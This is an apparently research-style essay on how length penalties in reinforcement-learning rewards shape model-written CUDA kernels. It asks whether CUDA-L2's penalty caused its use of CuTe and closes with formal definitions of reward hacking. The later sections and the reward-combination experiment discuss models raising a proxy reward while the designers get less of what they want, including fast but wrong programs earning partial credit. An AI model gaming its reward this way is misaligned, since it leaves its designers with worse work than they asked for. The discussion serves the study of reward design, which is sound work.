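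Other work supports the effect on wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *R²PO* (2026) reports a small measurement in which 100 steps of GRPO raised the average length of wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers still averaged 212.

How much the bias matters depends on the setting. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect under GRPO, because positive and negative advantages usually balance within an update. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that training with this loss was unstable on one small model, whose answers to the same question varied widely in length, and stable on another, whose answers varied less.

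It is unclear whether the bias affects the length of code. |o_i| is the length of the whole answer, including any reasoning before the program. Answers in the experiments by Chambon and colleagues typically had around 10,000 tokens, so a model can shorten its answers a great deal without changing the program. Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies on the quality of model-written code in *Beyond Passing Tests* and knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. The bias still complicates any test of a length penalty, because an ablation that sets β to zero but keeps GRPO's original loss would still reinforce successful programs more strongly per token when they are in shorter answers.

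### Ways of writing the length term

According to *DLER* (2025), training systems usually add the length term to the rest of the reward. There are several alternatives. These methods differ in whether a short program that doesn't work can score well, and in how strongly they push a model from writing raw code to using a library. In this table, c is 1 if a program passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

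| Form | Reward | When a short wrong program wins | Push towards shorter abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | cs − βL | Always against a longer wrong program; against a correct one if the extra lines cost more than s | β per line, whether or not the program works |
| Paid only if tests pass | c(s − βL) | Only against a correct program so long that βL exceeds s | β per line among correct programs |
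| Multiplied by correctness and speed | cs·e^(−βL) | Never | A fixed percentage of speed per line |
| Tie-break | cs, with length deciding between equally fast correct programs | Never | None unless speeds tie |
| Target length T | cs − β·max(0, L − T) | As for additive, but only lines beyond T count | None up to T, then β per line |

Su and colleagues' reward for CUDA-L2 subtracts its length penalty, as in the additive form. With a small β, this rarely puts a wrong program above a correct one. At β = 0.0001, a correct kernel with a speed ratio of 1 scores higher than an empty file unless the kernel has more than 10,000 lines. But at β = 0.003, the raw kernel from the first example would score −0.10, below the empty file's 0. The additive form also always ranks wrong programs by length, which matters most in groups where every program fails.

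Applying the length penalty only to correct programs solves the second problem. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends making secondary terms conditional on passing the tests where possible. This doesn't fully solve the first problem, because at β = 0.003 the raw kernel would still score below a failing program with a reward of 0. The designer also has to set the reward for failure below the lowest possible reward for success, for example at −1 with successes between 0 and 1.

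Even then, training can discourage a correct program for being long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group in which 15 of 16 answers are correct. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a length penalty may make the advantages of some longer correct answers negative. The paper therefore chooses the strength of its penalty so that a top-scoring answer of average length would not get a negative advantage. This does not protect a correct kernel that is much longer than average, such as the 400-line kernel with an advantage of −1.60.

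For very fast kernels, the multiplied form favours short code more strongly than the additive form does. With the factor e^(−βL) and β = 0.0001, a kernel that is 250 lines longer has to be about 2.5% faster to earn a higher reward, whatever the speeds involved. The additive form requires a speed ratio that is 0.025 higher. That is nearly the same condition for kernels about as fast as the reference, but for kernels four times as fast it amounts to only 0.6% more speed.

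Using length only to break ties still requires a tolerance, because measured speeds are almost never exactly equal. With a tolerance of 2%, the two kernels in the first example count as tied, since 1.10 is 1.9% higher than 1.08. The library kernel then wins because it is shorter, and a difference of one line would be enough. Giving length a tiny weight β instead doesn't avoid this problem under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a small length bonus into a full-sized advantage.

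A target length has no effect on programs shorter than the target, so its influence depends on where the designer sets it. The extreme version, which DLER describes for answers in general, gives zero reward to anything beyond a fixed limit. A limit of 300 lines would rule out the 400-line raw kernel however fast it was, but with a limit of 500, only speed would affect the reward. The limit effectively bans any abstraction level that can't fit a working kernel within it.

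### An experiment on combining rewards

Chambon and colleagues compared several ways of combining a reward for correctness with a reward for speed. They didn't test a length term, but using one raises the same question of whether wrong programs should get partial credit. They built a collection of 2,723 competitive-programming problems, added larger inputs to make differences in speed clear, and trained on about 1,000 of the problems. They counted a program as fast if it ranked in the faster half of human solutions.

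The collapsed reward gives full credit to programs that are both correct and fast enough, and none to the rest. The two-gate reward gives −1 to wrong programs and a higher reward to correct programs that are also fast. The additive blend can give wrong programs some credit for speed. The multitask version trains on correctness and speed as separate tasks in one run, and the last version rewards speed alone. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that were both correct and fast. All the speed rewards in the table use a pass-or-fail threshold.

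| Reward | 7B model: correct | 7B: correct and fast | 32B model: correct | 32B: correct and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the same tests, no speed reward | 46.9 | 20.6 | 71.5 | 35.6 |
| Collapsed | 46.2 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 50.4 |
| Two-gate | 47.6 | 29.8 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Additive blend | 35.8 | 25.4 | 68.3 | 49.9 |
| Multitask | 30.3 | 21.8 | not run | not run |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | not run | not run |

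On Qwen 2.5, the smaller model, the additive blend lowered correctness by about 11 points compared with training on tests alone. The researchers put the variation between repeated runs at only ±1.4 points. They attribute the drop to programs that were fast but wrong and still earned part of the reward. On CWM, the larger model, the drop was only about 3 points, and the additive blend produced nearly as many correct and fast programs as the collapsed reward.

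An additive length penalty can also reinforce wrong programs, because a wrong program can be very short. The risk would depend on the penalty's weight. A penalty worth a few hundredths of a point encourages wrong programs much less than a large bonus does, unless every program in the group fails.

Coarse speed rewards also worked better than fine-grained ones. With the two-gate reward on the smaller model, a pass-or-fail threshold gave 29.8% correct and fast programs, compared with 24.3% for a continuous score over the same range. Chambon and colleagues think coarser rewards filter out timing noise. But if the reward also penalizes length, a coarse speed reward leaves many programs tied on speed, and the length penalty determines which scores higher. If every speed ratio above 1.05 earned the same credit, the library kernel in the first example would score higher than the raw one at any β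 above zero.

To the researchers' surprise, models trained with the speed rewards tended to leave out class wrappers, method calls and unused parts of an interface. This code takes time to run, and the training tests didn't require it. A reward for speed alone can therefore change how a model organises its code.

### Why a length penalty can change the best program

Some extra rewards affect only how a model learns and leave the best program the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of them, known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. For a model writing a program, a state is the text so far. Each step from a state x to the next state x′ then earns an extra reward of

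$$F(x,x')=\gamma\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$$

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are added up, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every program for a given prompt starts from the same state. Training episodes here end after a finite number of steps, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that in this case the potential must also be zero at every end state. All programs then receive the same total extra reward, so their ranking doesn't change.

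A length penalty differs from potential-based shaping in what happens when the program ends. If the potential is −β times the number of lines so far, both subtract β from the reward for each new line. But the potential has to return to zero at the end, so the last step of a program with L lines would add back the full βL. A length penalty adds nothing back. Its total, −βL, differs from program to program, so it can rank the 150-line library kernel above the faster raw one.

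Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward for transitions without this form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the problem. But not every length penalty changes which program is best. At β = 0.00005 the raw kernel in the example is still best, and when the fastest correct program is also the shortest, it stays best at any β.

*Length Value Model* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. It uses a model's prediction of the remaining length as a potential, which gives feedback while the model is writing without changing the task. It contrasts this with a direct length penalty, which changes what the model is trained to do. The guarantee that the task stays the same assumes a fixed potential, so the paper recommends not updating the predictor during training.

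The guarantee also concerns only which policy is best, and training may still fail to find it. The prediction reward in Wang's experiments cancelled in a similar way and could add at most a small amount to any attempt's total. The theorem did not apply, because the potential depended on the agents' own predictions. GRPO also normalised individual step rewards instead of the totals, so the bound on the totals gave no protection.

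### Programs that training never tries

A length penalty can also affect the outcome indirectly, by changing which programs the model tries. The model learns only from programs it has written, and each update changes what it writes next. If library kernels score slightly higher early on, the model writes fewer raw kernels and has fewer chances to find optimisations that need raw code.

Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers use raw CUDA. A group of eight answers contains at least one raw kernel with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is over 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.05 and 8% when p is 0.01. Suppose also that one raw kernel in fifty contains a trick that raises its speed ratio to 1.30. With 400 lines and β = 0.0001, that kernel would score 1.26 after the length penalty, higher than the library kernel's 1.065. The trick appears once in 100 answers when half the answers are raw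 kernels, but only once in 5,000 when 1% are, and training may then end before the model writes it.

A length penalty could also lead to faster kernels, because a library may make a difficult optimisation easy to write, such as loading the next tiles while the tensor cores work on the current ones. A model that has switched to the library to shorten its code would then try that optimisation more often.

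Chambon and colleagues' results show that a reward can change which programs a model tries. They measured how often at least one of ten answers was correct and ranked in the fastest tenth of human solutions. For the smaller model, this rate was 9.6% after training on tests alone and 18.6% after training with their best speed reward, so the speed reward did more than make the model choose more reliably among programs it already wrote. They also suspect that training for correctness alone can make a model forget fast solutions. In one such run on a 32B version of Qwen 2.5, overall correctness rose between steps 1,000 and 10,000 while the share of programs that were both correct and fast fell from 22.2% to 21.1%, a drop small enough to be chance.

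In some systems the reward also affects which examples the model sees in its prompt. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put two earlier kernels and their speed scores into each prompt and had the model analyse why one was faster before writing a new one. They sampled the examples at random, favouring kernels with higher scores. If such a score included a length penalty, short kernels would appear in prompts more often, and the model could start imitating their use of a library before any update changed its parameters.

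## Whether the length penalty explains CUDA-L2's use of CuTe

Like CUDA-L1, CUDA-L2 puts earlier kernels and their speeds into each prompt. It also adds a length penalty to the reward, and Su and colleagues say this penalty is why the model tends to use CuTe for large matrices. Several other parts of the training also favoured CuTe, so the penalty may have had little effect on that choice.

### How the team trained the model

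Su and colleagues continued pretraining a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model on a wide range of CUDA code. Some of this code came from the web and some from established sources, including PyTorch, CUTLASS and NVIDIA's tutorials. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an instruction for each piece of web code. The team then used the instructions as search queries and added the documentation and code examples they found as context.

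Two stages of reinforcement learning followed. The first covered about 1,000 kernels for varied operations, such as convolution and attention, and rewarded only speed. The second covered only multiplication of matrices of 16-bit numbers, an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. M, N and K could each take ten values from 64 to 16,384, giving 1,000 combinations. All the kernels are for NVIDIA's A100 data-centre GPU. The model also received profiler measurements, such as memory throughput and cache efficiency, and could write its kernels with inline PTX, WMMA, CuTe or CUTLASS.

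The reward in the second stage combines speed, accuracy and length:

$$r=\bar s-\alpha\,\bar d-\beta L$$

Here s̄ is the speed ratio and d̄ is the error, each averaged over the test runs. The error in one run is the largest difference between corresponding entries of the kernel's output and a 32-bit result computed on a CPU. L is the length of the code. The coefficients α and β set how much reward a kernel loses per unit of error and per unit of length.

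The team compared the finished kernels with PyTorch's `torch.matmul` and three ways of using NVIDIA's libraries. The simplest is to call cuBLAS, which chooses an algorithm automatically. The other two use cuBLASLt, a lower-level interface that lets developers see the available algorithms. They can take the library's first suggestion ("heuristic") or time up to 100 suggestions and keep the fastest ("AutoTuning"). In offline mode the kernels ran back to back, and in server mode there were random pauses between runs, as in a live service.

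| Compared with | Average gain, offline | Average gain, server |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.matmul` | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| cuBLAS | 19.2% | 26.0% |
| cuBLASLt, heuristic | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| cuBLASLt, AutoTuning | 11.4% | 15.9% |

The figures for NVIDIA's libraries use whichever of two data layouts was faster. The gains varied a lot with problem size, from a speed ratio of about 1.4 on the smallest problems to about 1.0 on the largest.

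### The explanation in five steps

On small matrices, Su and colleagues observed, the model writes simple kernels directly in WMMA, with few pipeline stages and little synchronisation, and these run faster. On large matrices it leans towards CuTe. They put this down to the length penalty, because complex kernels take less code in CuTe than with raw intrinsics. Written out, the argument has five steps:

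1. The reward favours shorter code.
2. Complex kernels are shorter in CuTe than in raw CUDA.
3. Training therefore made the model use CuTe more for large matrices.
4. CuTe made it easier for the model to explore software pipelining, tile shapes and swizzling.
5. These techniques made the kernels for large matrices faster.

Software pipelining overlaps loading and computing. Swizzling comes in two forms. One rearranges data in shared memory so that threads don't wait for the same part of it. The other, block swizzling, changes the order in which blocks of threads run, so that blocks running at the same time use more of the same cached data.

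Steps 1 to 3 are about why the model used CuTe, and steps 4 and 5 are about what it gained from using it. CuTe could have helped the model a great deal even if the length penalty didn't influence its choice.

### How strong the penalty was

The reward subtracts βL, so it favours shorter code. How strongly depends on β, whose value Su and colleagues did not publish. Without it, nobody can work out how much loss of speed would cancel the benefit of saving a line.

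Even a small β could have mattered. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel β when the kernels in a group are about equally fast and timing noise is small. The team's benchmark procedure reduces noise by running each comparison in random order for at least 30 seconds after a 10-second warm-up. If the timings during training were equally careful, small differences in length could have changed which kernels got a positive advantage.

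The code listings that Su and colleagues published give a rough upper limit on the strength of the length penalty. One kernel uses double buffering, which means it keeps two sets of registers and fills one while the tensor cores use the other. Another fetches data several steps ahead instead of one. Both techniques take more code than the standard version, and the model used them anyway. A third change shortens the code by copying results straight from registers to shared memory at the end of the kernel, without a temporary copy. The penalty and the speed reward may both have favoured that change, so it doesn't help separate their effects.

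Suppose double buffering adds 10 lines and raises the speed ratio by 0.01. It then increases the reward only if β is below 0.001 per line. A β of 0.0009 is below that limit, but if CuTe saved 250 lines, as in the previous section's invented example, the saving would be worth 0.225 in speed ratio, far more than the usual difference between two well-tuned kernels. A penalty could therefore be too weak to remove useful optimisations of a few lines and still strong enough to determine which library the model uses.

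The listings would be even weaker evidence about β if the team picked its final kernels by speed alone, because the fastest kernels the model wrote may differ from those that training made most common.

### Whether CuTe makes these kernels shorter

Su and colleagues state that CuTe is more concise but give no line counts. *Steps 2–5*, a tutorial that places CuTe's Python version next to equivalent CUDA code, shows how CuTe could shorten a program. When copying a tile into shared memory, the copy itself is a single call in CuTe, while the CUDA version calculates each thread's row and column and then loops over four elements, with index arithmetic on both sides of the assignment.

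However, the CuTe version also needs code to describe how the threads are arranged and to divide the source and destination among them. This setup adds a fixed length, like the import in the break-even formula. A simple kernel may copy each matrix at only one point in its code, so the setup could be longer than the code it saves. A pipelined kernel copies tiles before the main loop and again inside it, and can use the same setup both times. So CuTe may shorten complex kernels and lengthen simple ones.

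Complete CuTe programs can be long. One matrix-multiplication example that NVIDIA distributes with CUTLASS has 524 lines, and a simpler one from NVIDIA has 470. These counts include the licence text and the code that launches and tests the kernel, so the kernels themselves are much shorter. A file's length can therefore depend heavily on code unrelated to the abstraction level.

The unit of length matters here as well, because CuTe should save proportionally more lines than characters. It replaces several lines of index arithmetic with one call, but its type and function names are long, such as `make_tiled_copy_tv`.

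A more serious gap is that the claim about conciseness compares CuTe with raw intrinsics, while the model chose WMMA for small matrices. If the alternative for large matrices was also WMMA, the length penalty would favour CuTe only if CuTe code were shorter than WMMA code, and Su and colleagues did not compare the two. WMMA calls are already short, so CuTe would save less code relative to WMMA than to raw intrinsics.

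The open-source library HGEMM, by the developers xlite-dev, would be a good place to compare code lengths, because it contains kernels for the same 16-bit matrix multiplication in WMMA, PTX and CuTe. Its documentation, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, compares the kernels' speeds but not their lengths. A fair comparison would pair kernels that use the same techniques, since a naive WMMA kernel is short mainly because it leaves out optimizations.

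### Other reasons for the model to use CuTe

The speed reward alone could have produced the same choice. On an NVIDIA L20, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the library's CuTe kernel was the fastest of its versions on large matrices:

| Version | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| WMMA | 105–113 |
| PTX | about 115 |
| CuTe | 116–117 |
| cuBLAS, for comparison | 105–115 |

In a separate set of timings on square matrices with 12,544 to 16,384 rows, the CuTe kernel was 0.9 to 1.8% faster than the PTX one, so a reward for speed alone would still slightly favor CuTe. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CuTe, because the two kernels also use different data layouts. The CuTe kernel swizzles its data in shared memory to avoid delays, whereas the library's kernels for the other layout add unused padding.

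The best interface also depends on the GPU. On an RTX 4090, the library's WMMA kernels were faster than its PTX kernels when the matrix dimensions were at least 8,192, but slower on small matrices. There are no results for the A100, so these timings can't establish which version would have been fastest in CUDA-L2's setting. They show, however, that speed can favour CuTe on large matrices without any length penalty.

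A second possible cause is that the team set out to teach the model about CuTe. Su and colleagues list several limitations of CUDA-L1, including its model's limited access to recent knowledge about CuTe and newer versions of CUTLASS. Their remedies included pretraining on CUTLASS code and adding retrieved documentation. A model recently trained on a lot of expert CuTe code will probably use CuTe more, especially in the large, heavily optimised kernels where experts use it.

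One small detail, the name of a setting, fits this account. The xlite-dev library has an argument called `swizzle_stride` in its WMMA, PTX and CuTe kernels, and Su and colleagues use the same name for the setting that controls block swizzling in CUDA-L2's kernels. The model may have learned from this library or from code like it, but both projects may also have taken the name from a common source, or the match may be a coincidence.

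The reward in the first stage of reinforcement learning contained no length penalty, which is another reason to doubt that the penalty explains the use of CuTe. If the model already tended to use CuTe for complex kernels by the end of that stage, the penalty could only have strengthened that tendency.

The prompts could also have strengthened the model's tendency to use CuTe. A fast CuTe kernel can appear in later prompts, and the model may copy its use of the library along with the optimisation, even when the kernel is longer than the alternatives. CuTe may also have raised the pass rate by reducing mistakes in index arithmetic.

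The use of WMMA on small matrices doesn't help to choose between these explanations. A simple WMMA kernel is probably both short and fast, so a length penalty and a speed reward would both favour it. Su and colleagues attribute the choice of WMMA for small matrices to speed. The simplest explanation for both small and large matrices would be that the model chose WMMA or CuTe according to which was faster.

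The model's choice of CuTe over ready-made CUTLASS kernels is slightly more informative. NVIDIA describes CuTe as the low-level layer from which CUTLASS 3.x builds its matrix-multiplication kernels. A program that uses a ready-made kernel only has to select options such as the data types and tile shape, so it can be shorter than a kernel written in CuTe. A very strong length penalty should therefore have pushed the model toward the ready-made kernels. The penalty may have been moderate, or the speed available from writing the kernel in CuTe may have outweighed the extra length. The model may also have rarely tried the ready-made kernels, which would have given training little chance to reinforce them.

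The speed reward and the deliberate training on CuTe code would together be enough to produce the reported pattern. The length penalty may have contributed, but the published evidence can be explained without it.

### Whether CuTe led to faster kernels

CuTe could well make advanced techniques easier to try. *From copy kernels to fast matrix multiplication*, a tutorial on CuTe for A100 and later server GPUs, builds its multiplication kernels on code from an earlier lesson about copying data. Its purpose is to show that CuTe's way of describing layouts extends cleanly to a full kernel, not to reach top speed. If a model can extend a working kernel in the same way, each new optimisation requires fewer changes and leaves less room for error.

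Most of the techniques are also available without CuTe. Several WMMA kernels in the xlite-dev library take the number of pipeline stages and the block-swizzling stride as arguments, as the CuTe kernel does. The exception is swizzling within shared memory. The library's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists it only for the CuTe and PTX versions, because WMMA hides how its threads read shared memory, so the programmer cannot match those reads to a swizzled layout. CuTe therefore gives a model one technique that WMMA lacks, while raw PTX supports all of them but requires more index arithmetic.

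A length penalty that makes CuTe attractive can also discourage optimisation in raw CUDA. Suppose pipelining raises the speed ratio by 0.05 and takes 60 extra lines in raw CUDA but only 15 in CuTe. At β = 0.001, adding it lowers the reward for a raw CUDA kernel by 0.01 but raises the reward for a CuTe kernel by 0.035, so training would favour pipelining only in CuTe. At β = 0.0001, adding it raises the reward for both, by 0.044 and 0.0485 respectively. A model under a strong penalty might therefore write plain, unpipelined kernels in raw CUDA instead of switching to CuTe.

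Su and colleagues say that the model turned to CuTe because it was shorter and then found it easier to explore, but easier exploration could itself explain the turn to CuTe. If CuTe makes exploration easier, the model will find more fast kernels when it uses CuTe, and the speed reward will make CuTe more common. Step 4 would then cause step 3, and the length of the code would play no role.

Models can write very fast kernels for large matrices in raw code. The multiplication kernels in *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4* use only plain CUDA and inline PTX, and Anthropic's model Claude generated all of the code. They ran 4.7% faster than cuBLAS on matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, though on a GB300, a much newer chip than the A100, and with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A model therefore doesn't need CuTe to beat NVIDIA's library, but without it, a model in training might need many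 more attempts.

The evidence that the techniques themselves produce speed is better. Su and colleagues give an example with M = 8,192, N = 512 and K = 2,048, in which the model cut the output matrix into tiles 160 rows high. Since 160 does not divide 8,192, the kernel adds rows of zeros to bring the total to 8,320, which means about 1.6% more work. The team then compared three tile heights against an autotuned cuBLASLt baseline:

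| Tile height | Speed compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% faster |
| 160 | 15.2% faster |
| 256 | 15.7% slower |

The unusual tile height of 160 rows accounts for nearly all of the gain. This test of one design choice shows how much tile shape can matter, but it covers only one problem and doesn't test CuTe. WMMA works with pieces 16 rows high, and 160 is a multiple of 16, so a WMMA kernel could use the same tile height.

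The team also measured how the chosen settings vary with problem size. Small values of K (up to 128) go with two or three pipeline stages, and values above 8,000 with six or more. Block swizzling appears in 44% of the kernels for problems with fewer than about 134 million multiplications (M × N × K), and in 99% of those with more than about 69 billion. Kernels for large problems therefore use more advanced techniques and, according to Su and colleagues, use CuTe more often, so problem size could explain both. The team published no matching count of how many kernels use CuTe or WMMA, so readers can't check whether CuTe kernels use more advanced techniques than WMMA kernels for problems of the same size.

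The speed results by size are only weak evidence against the claim that CuTe produced large gains. The model's advantage over NVIDIA's libraries almost disappears on the largest problems, where it tends to use CuTe, but those libraries are already close to the hardware's limit there. On the L20, cuBLAS reached 114.7 trillion operations per second for matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, about 96% of the chip's theoretical maximum of 119.5 trillion, so no kernel could have been more than about 4% faster. The problems in CUDA-L2's set range from about 262,000 multiplications to about 4.4 trillion, so fixed overheads such as starting the kernel matter far more for the smallest ones.

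A comparison with NVIDIA's libraries also doesn't show whether CuTe helped, because a CuTe kernel that only matches cuBLAS could still be much faster than the raw kernel the model would otherwise have written. Finding out would require comparing the model's CuTe kernels with the best kernels it could write without CuTe.

### What the released kernels could settle

The team, which published CUDA-L1 under the name DeepReinforce and now uses the name Ornith, has released its A100 kernels for all 1,000 problem sizes. Its code repository requires a copy of CUTLASS, which is consistent with the statement that some of the kernels use CuTe. As of November 2026, the repository had last been changed seven months earlier. Its list of planned work included kernels that add up results in 32 bits and kernels for three later generations of NVIDIA GPUs: Ada Lovelace, Hopper and Blackwell. A summary of the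 project on a news aggregator also mentions results for the RTX 3090 and the H100. This conflicts with the repository's list, because the H100 is a Hopper GPU. Neither the repository nor the summary mentions a training run with a different length penalty.

Independent speed measurements would also help test whether CUDA-L2's kernels are as fast as reported, which matters for step 5, but they would not show what effect the length penalty had. For CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues reported an average speed ratio of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. An outside tester then tried five problems, corrected the benchmarking, removed optimisations that the framework provides, and found speed ratios below 1.5. Li and colleagues updated their code in response. The five results are compatible with the reported median, but they show why a high average needs checking.

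Two checks on the released kernels would need no training. The first is to sort the 1,000 files by interface and see where the model switches from WMMA to CuTe. The second is to have a current model rewrite a sample of the CuTe kernels in WMMA and in raw CUDA, with the same tile shapes and number of stages. Counting the lines, characters and tokens of the versions that run equally fast would test whether CuTe is shorter. If it were longer, the published explanation would fail at step 2.

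### An experiment that would decide the matter

Finding out what the penalty did requires an ablation. The team would repeat the second stage of reinforcement learning with β set to zero and with several positive values, perhaps each ten times the last. Every run should start from the model produced by the first stage and use the same documents and the same rules for choosing examples. Each setting would need more than one run, because a kernel that happens to do well early can be reused as an example in later prompts and bias the whole run towards one library.

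The main measurement would be the share of kernels at each abstraction level, broken down by problem size. The researchers should count all the kernels the model writes, including those that fail the tests, because the final selected kernels are little evidence of how the model's choices changed. They would also need a rule for classifying files that mix levels, such as a CuTe kernel with a few lines of inline PTX. Sampling from the model before the second stage would show how much it used CuTe before any penalty applied.

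The competing explanations predict different results for large matrices:

| Main reason for using CuTe | CuTe share when β = 0 | CuTe share as β rises |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Low | Rises |
| Speed reward | High | Changes little while β is small |
| Pretraining and retrieved documents | High from the start | Changes little while β is small |
| Earlier kernels in the prompt | Differs between runs | Differs between runs |

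Several of these could be true at once, and then the share at β = 0 would be somewhere in the middle. A further run without the CuTe documents and examples would help separate the effect of teaching from the effect of speed.

Changing β may also change how fast the kernels are. If a strong penalty leads to simpler and slower kernels, the mix of libraries could shift just because simple kernels suit WMMA. The researchers should therefore also compare the libraries' shares among kernels with similar speed ratios on the same problem. They need the overall shares too, because if CuTe helps the model reach high speeds, comparing only similarly fast kernels hides part of CuTe's effect.

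One more run could test whether the length of the source code matters. Its reward would instead penalize the number of instructions in the compiled program, where CuTe's templates expand into ordinary code and lose most of their advantage in length. If the penalty on source code raised the use of CuTe and this one did not, the result would strongly support the published explanation. Running these tests on a smaller model would be cheaper than repeating them with a 671-billion-parameter model. The smaller model would need to be able to write working kernels in both CuTe and raw CUDA already, because training can't shift the balance between them if the model succeeds with only one.

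## Intended shaping, side effects and reward hacking

Even if an ablation showed that the length penalty made CUDA-L2's model use CuTe more often, the result would not show whether the change was good for the team. This would depend on whether the designers intended it and whether it gave them more or less of what they want.

Intended shaping is a change that the designers aimed for. Su and colleagues added the length penalty to get concise code, so any shortening of kernels that it causes would be intended shaping. A side effect is a change that the reward causes but nobody aimed for, and it can be good, bad or neutral. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward while the designers get less of what they want.

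The same change can be both intended shaping and reward hacking. A team might ask for shorter code, get it, and find six months later that nobody can maintain it. A bad side effect, on the other hand, isn't reward hacking unless it raises the proxy reward. Each label needs its own evidence:

- For intended shaping, the designers named the change as a goal before training, and a run without the relevant reward term shows less of it.
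- For a side effect, the same comparison shows a difference that nobody had named as a goal.
- For reward hacking, the proxy reward is higher than in some comparison case, and a separate measure of what the designers want is lower.

The choice of comparison case matters a great deal for reward hacking, and the two main formal definitions choose differently.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare every pair of policies in a set. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next, such as a language model's probabilities for the next token. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average total rewards that policy π earns under two reward functions, the functions are hackable when the set contains two policies π and π′ with

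$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In the earlier invented example, the raw kernel had a speed ratio of 1.10 and the library kernel 1.08, but the length penalty gave the library kernel the higher reward. If the designers want only speed, their proxy and their true reward rank these two kernels in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The definition does not depend on the size of the speed difference, which here is 0.02 in the speed ratio.

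Rewards can be hackable even when they rank every program in the same order. Consider three correct kernels, again invented:

| Kernel | Speed ratio | Lines | Reward at β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 100 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.10 | 600 | 1.04 |
| C | 1.20 | 100 | 1.19 |

C is the fastest program and earns the highest reward, and A is the slowest and earns the lowest. But a model chooses among programs at random, so training compares averages, and average speed and average reward can rank models differently. A model that always writes B has an average speed ratio of 1.10 and an average reward of 1.04. A model that writes C 40% of the time and A 60% of the time has a lower average speed ratio, 1.08, but a higher average reward, 1.07.

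This problem is general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every small variation on it. This is true of the set of all policies and of the set of policies whose reward is within a fixed distance of the best. The proof assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Under those assumptions, adding a length penalty to a perfect reward makes it hackable unless the penalty leaves the order of all policies unchanged.

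For a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If all the rooms matter equally, a reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two. The same problem arises for code if speed, readability and portability are each either present or absent and all equally valuable. A reward for speed alone would rank a fast program that is neither readable nor portable above a slow one that is both.

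The theorem doesn't prove that any particular model will hack its reward. A neural network can produce only the policies that its parameters allow, and these may not include every small variation. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

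### Comparing with the model before training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the trained policy with a base policy, which for a language model can be the model before reward training. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

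The two definitions can classify a shift towards a library differently. Suppose the model's kernels start with an average speed ratio of 0.9 and reach 1.08 after training with a length penalty, but would have reached 1.10 without it. If the designers want only speed, the rewards are hackable under one definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking, because the kernels are faster than before training. Neither definition isolates the effect of the penalty, which is the difference between the runs with and without it, here a loss of 0.02.

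Shortness alone may not qualify as a proxy for quality. It would have to correlate with kernel quality in the model's output before training, but techniques such as pipelining tend to make kernels both longer and faster. A reward that combines speed with a small length penalty could qualify, because most of its correlation with quality would come from speed.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the true reward R improves when training raises the proxy R̃:

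$$\Delta_R\ge\frac{\Delta_{\tilde R}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Each Δ is the trained model's average gain in that reward over the base model, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base model. χ² measures how far training has moved the model's behaviour. The result assumes that the base model has some chance of doing anything the trained model does.

For example, let r be 0.8 and let training raise the proxy by 1.2 standard deviations. Suppose library kernels go from 20% of the model's output to 80%, and the mix of programs within each type stays the same. Then χ² is 2.25 and the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. For the same proxy gain, this lower limit falls as the model shifts further from its earlier habits. If library kernels start at 5% instead, χ² is about 11.8 and the limit is about −1.08, so the earlier correlation no longer rules out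 a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. The one most like a length penalty simulates diabetes treatment. Its true reward measures patients' health, while its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from the base policy's −72.6 thousand to −599 thousand. Penalising χ² divergence from the base policy raised it to −47.6 thousand. However, when Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin with a different penalty for moving away from the base model, the penalty slowed learning without making training more stable.

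### Four ways that optimising a measure can fail

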